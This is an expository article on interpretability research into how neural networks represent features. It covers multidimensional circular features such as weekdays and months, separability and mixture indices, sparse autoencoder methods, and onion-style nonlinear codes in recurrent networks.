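Suppose a network places the four seasons on a circle, with spring at 0 degrees, summer at 90, autumn at 180 and winter at 270, and that all four are equally common. After we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the first coordinate is positive for spring and summer and negative for autumn and winter. The second is positive for summer and autumn and negative for winter and spring. Each combination of signs has a probability of 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, so the coordinates are independent and S is zero. However natural the cycle of the seasons may seem, the definition treats it as two yes-or-no features. (A probe that has to separate spring and autumn from summer and winter would face the same XOR problem as the disc colors in Othello-GPT.)

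The square is also a mixture. Spring and autumn lie on one of the original axes and summer and winter on the other, so each point has one coordinate equal to zero. A band along either axis contains half the points.

These results depend on how often each season occurs. If summer makes up 40% of the cases and the others 20% each, the smallest mutual information rises from zero to 0.02 bits. The feature is then no longer strictly separable, but the index hardly changes, which is why the score is graded.

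For the weekdays, place seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, without noise. The mutual information is

I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b),

where H is the entropy, the number of bits needed on average to specify a value. The two coordinates together identify the day, so H(a, b) = log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. At most angles, the seven days also have seven different values on each axis. Each coordinate alone then identifies the day, and I is 2.81 bits.

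The mutual information falls only if some days share a value. If the first axis passes through Monday's corner, Tuesday and Sunday share a value on it, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. This gives

H(a) = (1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.95 bits.

The second coordinate still identifies the day, so I is also 1.95 bits. A lower value would require both perpendicular axes to produce such pairs at once. This is impossible because the axes that produce them are 180/7 (about 25.7) degrees apart, and 90 is not a multiple of that. So 1.95 bits is the minimum, and the heptagon is far from separable.

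For twelve months at the corners of a dodecagon, the minimum mutual information is slightly lower, at 1.58 bits. It occurs when the axes lie halfway between corners. Each coordinate then takes six values, and the mutual information is 2 log₂ 6 − log₂ 12 = log₂ 3.

The table compares these shapes with a Gaussian cloud and a uniform circle.

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
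| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Square (four seasons) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heptagon (seven weekdays) | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |
| Dodecagon (twelve months) | 1.58 bits | 0.25 |
| Uniform circle | infinite | 0.22 |

A Gaussian is always separable, because we can rotate it until its coordinates are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. Its mixture index is the share of points within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean. On the heptagon, the band around a line can contain at most two of the seven corners. On the circle, the best band lies just inside the edge and covers an arc of about 79 degrees, or 22% of the circumference.

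The two coordinates of points on an exact circle have infinite mutual information because each determines the other exactly, up to its sign. Noise makes the value finite, and when the noise is small, halving it adds about one bit. The histogram grid also limits the estimate because it misses detail finer than its cells, which are about a tenth of the circle's radius wide. With few points, random clumps look like dependence and raise the estimate. An index of 0.8 bits, for example, therefore has no fixed meaning, and we can only compare features measured with the same grid and similar amounts of data and noise.

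The definition also leaves it unclear whether the heptagon is a mixture. The formula requires only that b is zero for some share of the inputs and nonzero for the rest. A line through Monday and Tuesday meets this condition with w = 2/7, so the noise-free heptagon is reducible under the formula. Engels and colleagues also describe the condition as a and b never being active at the same time. This is stricter, because all seven corners would have to lie on two perpendicular lines, and two lines can pass through at most four of them. The second reading fits the paper's aims better, but the choice matters less with the mixture index, since the heptagon's 0.29 is low on either reading.

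A more practical problem is that the tests work on planes, while a feature may have more dimensions. In five dimensions a rotation has ten angles, which gives too many combinations to search on a fine grid. Testing single planes instead can make a reducible feature look irreducible. For example, projecting a one-hot code for the seven weekdays onto the plane with axes cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), where d is the day number, gives a regular heptagon with a mixture index of 2/7. In the full seven dimensions, however, a band can contain every day but one, so the index is 6/7.

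This is unlikely to explain the circles in real models. With a one-hot code and equally common days, no plane has more variance than another, so nothing would make the days appear in calendar order in the leading components. But it shows that a low mixture index in one plane doesn't rule out separate features for the seven days.

### From irreducible features to clusters of directions

The definition allowed Engels and colleagues to extend the idea of superposition to features with several dimensions. Their multidimensional superposition hypothesis writes the activation vector as

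h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is an irreducible, low-dimensional feature that is active on only a few inputs, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. The subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two of them is at most a small number δ. The original hypothesis is the special case where every feature is one-dimensional.

Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such features can still grow exponentially with the length of h. In their lower bound, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension, so going from one dimension to two cuts it to a quarter. If this bound is close to the truth, training should strongly favor features with as few dimensions as possible. But their upper bound is exponentially higher, so we don't know how much extra dimensions reduce the number of features that h can hold.

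To find irreducible features, they used sparse autoencoders, even though these describe the activation vector with single directions. They did so because a sparse autoencoder should represent a circle with many directions instead of two. With only two, both would have to be active for nearly every point, which increases the sparsity penalty. For a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular axes, the L1 penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41 if the autoencoder uses both axes, but only 1 if the point has its own direction. The autoencoder should therefore learn directions all around the circle. Neighboring directions are similar, so grouping directions by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) should recover the circle.

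Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove parts of this argument. They show that under an L1 penalty, adding a direction lowers the best achievable loss even if the existing ones can already reconstruct the feature exactly. They also prove a lower bound on the number of directions N needed if at most k can be active at once and the feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace, where d is greater than k:

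N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

Here t is the length of the feature's vector, ε is now the allowed error, and C is a constant. For a plane with one active direction at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions. On a circle, using a direction to reconstruct a point at angle φ from it gives a relative error of sin φ. To keep the error within 10%, φ must be at most 5.7 degrees. Each direction then covers 11.5 degrees, so covering the circle takes 32 directions.

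Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. They trained an autoencoder with 64 directions, and clustering recovered both circles almost exactly.

### The search through GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

They then applied the method to about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2, grouped into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activation vectors using only that cluster's directions, excluding inputs that activated none of them. They projected the reconstructions onto up to four planes (principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5) and averaged each index over the planes.

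They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, which changes the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembles a cone.

| Ranking of the 1,000 clusters | Weekdays | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
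| By S × (1 − M_ε) | 9 | 28 | 15 |
| By the better of the cluster's two ranks, one for each index | 8 | 105 | 12 |

According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most clusters scored below 0.2 on the separability index and above 0.4 on the mixture index, so most look reducible. All three circles are in the top 3% under the first ranking, but the months drop to the top 11% under the second, on the same data. Engels and colleagues had already found the circles by eye, so the rankings show that the indices agree with human judgment on three examples, but not how often a high-scoring cluster is a meaningful feature. Eight clusters ranked above the weekdays, and the researchers are unsure whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring ones.

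Mistral 7B gave fewer results. Its layer 8 autoencoder had 65,536 directions, too many for the first clustering method, so the researchers linked each direction to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters. They found days and months again, but no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

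They suggest several possible reasons. There may be few such features, most may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them. Later work supports the third. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared five ways of grouping autoencoder directions from Llama 3.1 8B. They took three directions each for colors, days and temperature, and checked which measures grouped directions for the same concept together. Cosine similarity failed. The best measures were how often one direction is active when another is, and the couplings of an Ising model, a model from physics. These couplings estimate whether two directions tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other directions.

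Grouping an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity can separate directions that belong to the same feature. If the autoencoder has one direction for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, neighboring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps them in one group. If it represents the four seasons in the same way, neighbors are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of 0, so the same threshold separates them. It also separates two perpendicular directions that span the plane. In both cases, the pattern of activity still shows that the directions belong together.

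This comparison is small, with nine directions in total. But when Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising couplings to search without labels, they recovered the groups for temperature, colors and political bias. They also found a curve they had not looked for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. So the clustering method is probably at least part of the reason so few multidimensional features have been found. They still consider grouping after training unreliable, because many directions respond to several concepts.

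### What a statistical test leaves out

Both indices describe how a feature's values are distributed, not how the network uses them. A network could store two statistically independent variables in a plane and always use them together, or it could use two dependent variables separately. For example, one part of the model might use only latitude to predict the climate while another uses only longitude to predict the time zone, even if latitude and longitude are statistically dependent.

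Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions. For a given set of prompts, they call a subspace a representation space if copying its contents from one prompt into another always changes the second prompt's answer to the first's. Such a space is reducible if it splits into two smaller orthogonal ones whose separate effects on the output add up to their joint effect. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a particular task and so cannot guide an open-ended search.

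The two approaches could be combined by using the indices to filter features, then intervening on those that pass. This has partly been done for the weekday circle. Experiments showed that setting the day's position on the circle changes a model's answers, but they did not test whether the two coordinates can act separately.

### Points between the days

In his note for Anthropic, Olah asked how a multidimensional feature differs from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together, and suggested continuity as a criterion. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of days of the week seems to be more than a set of seven points.

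Engels and colleagues also tested for continuity, though their definition doesn't require it. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activation vectors from layer 30 of 32 in the plane of the weekdays. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version closer to the day after. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The circles from the Mistral autoencoder also had intermediate points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

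This is what we would expect from a continuous feature, but seven separate day vectors could also produce it. Given a time late on Tuesday, the model might partly activate the vectors for both Tuesday and Wednesday, perhaps because either word is likely to be relevant soon. The sum of the two vectors at half strength lies on the straight line between their corners, cos(π/7) or about 0.90 radii from the center, while a point on a true circle would be 1 radius away. That difference is much smaller than the scatter of weekday vectors in ordinary text, so the plots can't distinguish a continuous circle from a blend of neighboring days.

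Bhalla and colleagues tested whether positions between the days affect Llama's output. They moved its activation vector step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the output token probabilities changed smoothly. They found the same for colors and temperatures. This is stronger evidence of continuity than a plot because it involves the model's behavior. But the probabilities would also change smoothly if the model compared the vector with seven fixed directions, since its output is a smooth function of the vector. A better test would be whether a position between two days produces an answer that suits neither, such as a time close to midnight. The earlier weekday experiments disagreed on whether intermediate positions matter, so it remains unsettled whether the model represents the days continuously. Continuity is more plausible for quantities such as temperature,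 which have meaningful values in between.

### Describing a curve with many one-dimensional features

A defender of one-dimensional features can object that any of these shapes can be described using single directions. For example, we can describe a circle by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, or by seven directions, one for each day of the week. Olah thought it plausible that every multidimensional feature can be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones.

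The objection is mathematically correct, so the question is which description is more useful. The two coordinates depend on each other, as the 1.95 bits show, and no choice of axes in the plane is better than the others. A description using seven directions leaves out the order of the days. Olah suggests looking for a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describes the shape especially naturally. The one-dimensional description is better if the network has such a basis, for instance because later weights use only certain directions. Otherwise, it requires an arbitrary choice of basis.

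In the artificial example with a single circle and ten directions, Engels and colleagues found that the autoencoder's directions spread around the circle at arbitrary positions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness may explain why autoencoders trained twice on the same model learn different directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its loss by covering a curve with more and more directions, which may leave fewer for rare features.

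Sometimes, however, the directions suggest a real division. Bhalla and colleagues examined how autoencoders represent years in Llama. Most of the autoencoders had some directions that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. If the model stores digit and decade at right angles, and all combinations are about equally common, then the year counts as two features under the definition. The circle that Engels and colleagues found for years in GPT-2 doesn't contradict this, because they studied a different model and examined only a few planes.

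### Splitting the activation space into subspaces

Newer methods search for whole subspaces instead of assembling them from single directions. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the entire activation vector into parts that are as independent as possible. Their method rotates the vector and cuts it into blocks of coordinates. Training chooses the rotation that brings each point close to its nearest neighbor within each block. If a block mixes two unrelated variables, its points are spread over every combination of their values, so nearest neighbors are farther apart. During training, the method also measures the mutual information between blocks and merges any two blocks for which this value stays above a threshold.

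In a toy network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method found the two groups almost perfectly. For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn ran five tests based on mechanisms that earlier researchers had worked out, such as how the model keeps track of the previous word. They changed one piece of information in the input, copied one block at a time, and used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if the effect is spread evenly across blocks and close to 1 if a single block has nearly all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clustered autoencoder directions and 0.21 for a random rotation, though clustering did better on some measures in two of the five tests. The 0.71 is probably somewhat too high because Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best settings.

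The method also worked on models with up to about 2 billion parameters. The prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B contained a false statement about a person, followed by a question about the same fact. One block of 256 dimensions affected whether the model answered from what it had learned in training, and another block of 64 affected whether it repeated the false statement.

Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their blocks holds one irreducible feature, but their method can't show this. It tests for independence, the first condition in the definition, but deliberately keeps mixtures together. Each block is meant to hold values that exclude each other, such as the possible identities of the current token, and under the second condition such values form a mixture, like the dog breeds. Keeping them together may be better for describing a network's variables, because "breed" is a more useful unit than a separate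 feature for each breed. The blocks also start with at least 32 dimensions, so a two-dimensional circle would share its block with other features.

Another approach is to change the autoencoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which rebuilds the activation vector from a few small subspaces, called blocks, instead of single directions. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested it on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. They matched each feature to the block that was active at the same times and measured how much of the feature's variance the block explained.

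| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder directions grouped after training (best method) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The low score for single directions is expected because one direction cannot reproduce a circle. Grouped directions are a fairer comparison, and the featurizer's advantage over them is smaller, though it grows when features tend to occur together. The conditions also favored the featurizer, because the researchers matched the block size and the number of active blocks to the data.

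Some curved features were split between two blocks at right angles, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. The opposite error also occurred, and up to three straight-line features shared one three-dimensional block. The number of dimensions in a block is therefore not evidence that the feature needs them, and a researcher would still have to apply a test such as the separability index to the block's contents. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in two real vision models were spread over several blocks.

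Dalili and Mahdavi let the number of dimensions in each group vary by adding a penalty that removes unneeded ones. In Mistral 7B, 77 directions in an ordinary autoencoder responded to the names of months, compared with only 8 groups in theirs. The most active group contained all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. In matched tests on GPT-2, their autoencoder was better at predicting, from a few coordinates, which member of a family was present, such as which month, but it reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately.

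*From Directions to Regions* (2026) allows a feature's axes to vary across the activation space. It divides the space into regions and fits a few directions of variation within each, which suits a curve whose direction changes along its length. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units that respond to squares and products of coordinates. They report that multidimensional shapes are very common in language models, and that these units reduce the reconstruction error. This need not conflict with the handful of circles that Engels and colleagues found, because a unit with several dimensions can reduce the error by combining features that often occur together, even if each of them is one-dimensional.

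## Nonlinear encodings: the onion code of recurrent networks

The circle of weekdays lies in a two-dimensional plane. Linear probes can read both dimensions, and a researcher can change the day by moving the activation vector within the plane. A nonlinear encoding has no such subspace. Other variables affect any directions a researcher picks, so a linear probe can't read the variable reliably, and copying the activation's components along those directions from another run changes the other variables too.

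### Two variables in one number

Suppose a network stores two independent variables a and b, each +1 or −1 equally often, in one number:

h = a + 0.1b.

| a | b | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The sign of h gives a. Subtracting a and multiplying by 10 then gives b exactly. But b alternates between −1 and 1 as h increases, so a probe with a single threshold gets b right in at most three of the four cases. Linear regression hardly improves on a constant guess. The covariance of h and b is 0.1, and their variances are 1.01 and 1, so the share of b's variance that the regression explains is

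R² = 0.1² / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%.

The encoding is a weighted sum, so h is linear in a and b, although b is not linear in h. No linear function can undo a map from two numbers to one, but a nonlinear function can in this case because a and b each take only two values.

Adding 0.2 to h changes b from −1 to 1 and leaves a unchanged. If b was already 1, the same edit makes h 1.3 or −0.7, which correspond to no values of a and b. An edit that sets b to 1 regardless of its old value must first decode b, which takes a nonlinear operation. Copying h from another run doesn't help, because that copies a as well as b.

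More variables can be added at smaller scales. With h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c, the terms for b and c add up to at most 0.56 in magnitude, so h still has the same sign as a. If h is 0.76, then a = 1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so b = −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so c = 1. Each step removes the largest remaining term and exposes the next, which is why Csordás and colleagues call such codes onion representations.

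### Networks that repeat a sequence

They found such a code in networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older architecture that reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single state vector. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the network receives a start marker and must output the sequence in order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input, and this feedback turns out to be essential.

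There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens, and the training set had one million sequences, so the networks can't have memorized the task. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes, with state vectors of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

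When the output phase begins, the state vector is the network's only record of the sequence, so it must encode which token was at which position.

### Swapping parts of the state between runs

To find out how the state stores the tokens, the researchers used interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's activations on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). If the copied part encodes only a certain variable, the output should be what the network would produce for the base input with the source's value of that variable.

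Copying single neurons often fails because a feature need not line up with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that decides whether two inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden neurons contain (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs "yes" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

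If we copy p from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the answer should change to "yes". Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which still means "no". Rotating both vectors back by 20 degrees makes their coordinates p and q. If we then copy the first coordinate and rotate forward, we get (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88 and means "yes".

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn a rotation in which copying certain coordinates changes the output as predicted. Researchers originally had to choose how many coordinates each variable gets, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number during training. Csordás and colleagues also learn to assign each rotated coordinate to one position in the sequence or to none. Positions may need different numbers of coordinates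 because short sequences leave later positions empty.

Suppose the target output is "b d a c" and the swap covers positions 1 and 3. The base input could be "k d m c" and the source "b r a e". After the researchers copy the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the source to the base, the network should output "b d a c". In the tests, each position had a 50% chance of being swapped.

### Three hypotheses about the code

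The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. This was true of the largest networks, but in networks with 48 or 64 units the swaps never worked.

They then tried pairs of neighboring tokens. With feedback, a network could compare the token it has just produced with the first member of each stored pair and output the second member. This can't be the whole mechanism, since a repeated token would match several pairs. Subspaces for pairs explained the results for networks with 256 units and about half of those at 128, but none at the two smallest sizes.

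The third hypothesis was the onion code, in which a token has the same direction at every position and the length of its vector indicates the position. To replace the token at position j, the researchers edited the state as follows:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

E contains a learned vector for each token, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and s_j is the scale for position j. The parameters g, γ, β and b are also learned, with separate values for every coordinate. The main term is gγ^j, which shrinks exponentially if γ is below 1.

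The table gives the share of sequences that the network output without any error after the edit.

| Units in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap of subspaces for token pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

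When γ and β were both fixed at 1, so that the scale no longer decayed exponentially, the onion edit reached only 21% at 64 units.

The single-token swap is a harder test than the onion edit because it usually changes several tokens at once. The swap for token pairs is a fairer comparison because it replaces one token at a time, as the onion edit does. It still scores 0.01 on the small networks.

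The onion edit also works on the largest networks, where every position has its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show that a network lacks a linear code. The evidence for a nonlinear code in the small networks is that the onion edit works and subspace swaps fail.

### How the gates produce the layers

The idea for the onion hypothesis came from looking at the networks' gates. At each step, a GRU mixes its old state with a vector of new values u:

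h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t.

Each entry of z_t is a gate between 0 (keep the old value) and 1 (replace it). The new values depend on the current token and partly on the old state. If we ignore the old state's influence on them, the weight of token j in one coordinate of the final state is

z_j (1 − z_{j+1}) (1 − z_{j+2}) … (1 − z_L),

where L is the length of the sequence. Suppose the gate closes gradually, with values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens. Their weights are then 0.50, 0.27 and 0.10. Each is larger than the sum of the later ones, which is what peeling requires.

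In the 64-unit network, all gates close gradually and at about the same time, while in the 1,024-unit network they close abruptly and at different times for different coordinates. If a coordinate's gate is 1 up to the third token and 0 afterwards, the third token has a weight of 1 and all others have 0. That coordinate then stores only the third token, as in a linear code.

The gates of the small network close together, which affects what a linear probe can read. Suppose two coordinates instead stored x₁ and x₂ with different rates of decay, as 0.5x₁ + x₂ and 0.9x₁ + x₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.4x₁, so a linear probe could read x₁, and then x₂ as well. With equal rates, the coordinates would be identical and their difference would be zero.

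The onion edit lets each coordinate decay at its own rate, so the direction of a token's vector can change somewhat with position. The edit's success is therefore good evidence that the code depends on scale, but weaker evidence that the direction stays exactly the same.

Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model to check that peeling can solve the task. It adds each input token's vector to a memory at 0.4 times the previous scale. After outputting each token, it subtracts that token's vector at the same scale. The researchers fixed this procedure and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five copies repeated every test sequence correctly.

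### Why the usual nonlinear probe fails too

Linear and nonlinear probes both failed on the small GRUs, although a nonlinear encoding might be expected to defeat only the linear probe, as in the original Othello-GPT results. To find out why, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of networks that received only a blank token at each output step. The next table compares the two kinds of network at 64 units.

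| Test at 64 units | Trained with feedback | Trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU decoder, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| New GRU decoder, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Swap of single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Swap of subspaces for token pairs | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |

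The linear and nonlinear probes had to predict the whole sequence at once from the state. The peeling probe predicts one token, subtracts that token's vector at the right scale, and repeats. It uses a small nonlinear classifier at every step, so it differs from the ordinary nonlinear probe mainly in the subtraction. A GRU that receives feedback can do the same, using the token it has just produced to determine what to remove.

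All these figures count a sequence as correct only if every token is correct, so partial success is hard to see. A probe that gets each token right half the time, with independent errors, would get all six tokens of a sequence right less than 2% of the time. The probes may therefore have decoded some of the tokens, and the first token should be the easiest because it has the largest scale.

The networks without feedback also serve as a control for the search method. DAS's swaps for token pairs worked 95% of the time on them, so DAS can find subspaces in a state of only 64 numbers. The onion edit did much worse on these networks, so it isn't flexible enough to fit every code. At 48 units the control is inconclusive, because the pair swap worked only 18% of the time and the networks without feedback did not learn the task well.

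The comparison suggests that lack of space doesn't fully explain why small networks use an onion code. A linear code needs a direction for each combination of token and position, or 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives 300), while an onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales. Yet 64 units were enough for a mostly linear code when there was no feedback. At this size, the network seems to learn the onion code because feedback makes it easy to decode, not because a linear code is impossible. Lack of space is a better explanation at 48 units.

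### What the result refutes

The small GRUs are a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which Csordás and colleagues state as the claim that networks learn only linear encodings. The GRUs clearly use the tokens, since they repeat them, but neither linear probes nor subspace swaps can isolate the tokens.

The result counts less against Olah's version, which he based on addition and scaling. An onion code meets his first condition, because it adds up one vector per token. It does not meet his second condition, that a longer vector means a more intense feature, because lengthening a token's vector moves the token to an earlier position. The code also isn't linearly readable, because the smaller terms become readable only after the larger ones are removed.

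Csordás and colleagues show that the code is still orderly. The peeling probe turns the state into a list of token vectors plus a remainder, and a weighted sum turns the list back into the state. In these coordinates, a researcher can replace one token without affecting the others. The conversion works like a featurizer, but it is only approximate because the probe makes errors on about 2% of sequences.

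A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these networks are tiny, that few current language models use their architecture, and that the same architecture learned linear codes when the networks were larger. The task also suits an onion code unusually well, because the network always needs the tokens in the order it stored them, and it can't read the fifth token from an onion code without decoding the first four. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but answer that large language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, so they may face the same pressure to compress.

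That is a reason to look for nonlinear codes in large models, but it isn't evidence that they exist. Transformers can use superposition when they have more features than dimensions, and attention gives them access to earlier tokens, so they don't have to store a whole sequence in one vector. Numerical precision also limits how many layers an onion can have. If each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as the previous one, the ninth is about 1/1,500 as long as the first. The GRUs still learned such codes with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many coordinates stored the same information and the rounding errors averaged out.

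### A second recurrent network

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested the onion hypothesis on an LSTM that repeats English words. The network had learned the 30,000 most frequent words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds), and it also repeated 97% of made-up words correctly. Its state is two vectors of 128 numbers each.

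The researchers measured how much each new phoneme changed the state. The changes became smaller towards the end of a word, as an onion code predicts, but their direction also varied with position. The vectors for the same phoneme were similar at neighboring positions and almost at right angles at distant ones.

They therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as the position increases. To compare the hypotheses, they edited the state in a way that should change one phoneme in a word.

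| Edit | Target is a made-up word | Target is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of single-position subspaces | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Swap of subspaces for two neighboring positions | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The subspace swaps fail here too, so the GRU result is less likely to be peculiar to one architecture or to random sequences. Real words may score higher because the network learned only real words and tends to produce them. This would also explain why accuracy rose from 0.722 to 0.866 when the researchers excluded made-up words containing three-phoneme combinations that never occur in the training words.

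The spiral edit has fewer parameters than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better scores. Its advantage was largest from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are too small to tell apart easily. The evidence for the exact formula is less clear. Rotation helped when combined with a scale that always shrinks, but adding it to the original onion formula reduced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62.

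If distant positions use nearly perpendicular directions, the code lies between an onion and a set of separate subspaces. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle between positions grows in larger networks, which would connect the results from small GRUs with those from large ones. Their own results come from a single trained network.

Even small recurrent networks don't always learn an onion code. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained simple recurrent networks with 32 units on artificial data with five independent factors. Linear regression recovered all five factors from the networks' state.

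### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are a newer kind of recurrent network, and some language models use them in place of attention. They would be a natural place to look for an onion code. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) writes their state as

h_t = Σⱼ (A_{j+1} A_{j+2} … A_t) Bⱼ xⱼ.

Each input xⱼ enters the state through a matrix Bⱼ, and every later step multiplies its contribution by another decay matrix A. This resembles the formula for the GRU's weights. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), Mamba computes a gate from the current token's representation. A high gate value nearly resets the state and writes in the new token, while a low value preserves the existing state.

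So these models could store tokens at different scales, but the formula doesn't show that they do. If different coordinates decay at different rates, a linear probe may still separate the tokens, as in the example with 0.5x₁ + x₂ and 0.9x₁ + x₂. The gate also depends on the token's representation and not directly on its position, so the gates could close steadily over a sequence, as in the small GRUs, only if that representation included position. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with state-space models in mind, but did not test any state-space models.

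### Transformers and language models

The evidence for nonlinear encodings in transformers is weak. Lee and colleagues list the onion code in their survey's table of counterexamples, but only for a GRU. Most of the transformer cases in that table are circles and spirals, which linear probes can read once they target the right coordinates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes onion-like codes to small language models as well as recurrent networks, but the experiments it cites, by Csordás and colleagues, used only GRUs.

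Some researchers have looked for information in the length of a transformer's activation vector. Such a code would be nonlinear, because length is the square root of a sum of squares. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports evidence that length encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and limits it to models with LayerNorm.

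The length of a token's activation vector seems to be a poor code for the token's position. Transformers without explicit position information can still learn the order of their input, and earlier work proposed that they use the variance of the activation vector, which tends to fall along the sequence. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) scored how well vector length alone puts positions in the right order. Before training, the score was at least 0.97 in every layer. After training on addition or on reversing a sequence, it fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 in the last two layers. The similarity between neighboring tokens' vectors was generally a better guide to position.

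Comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes on language models have given mixed results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations, across 72 combinations of six models and twelve tasks. In 61 of them, the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier activation vector, recovered the answer. One more required the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction. In five others only a nonlinear probe worked, and in the remaining five none of the methods did.

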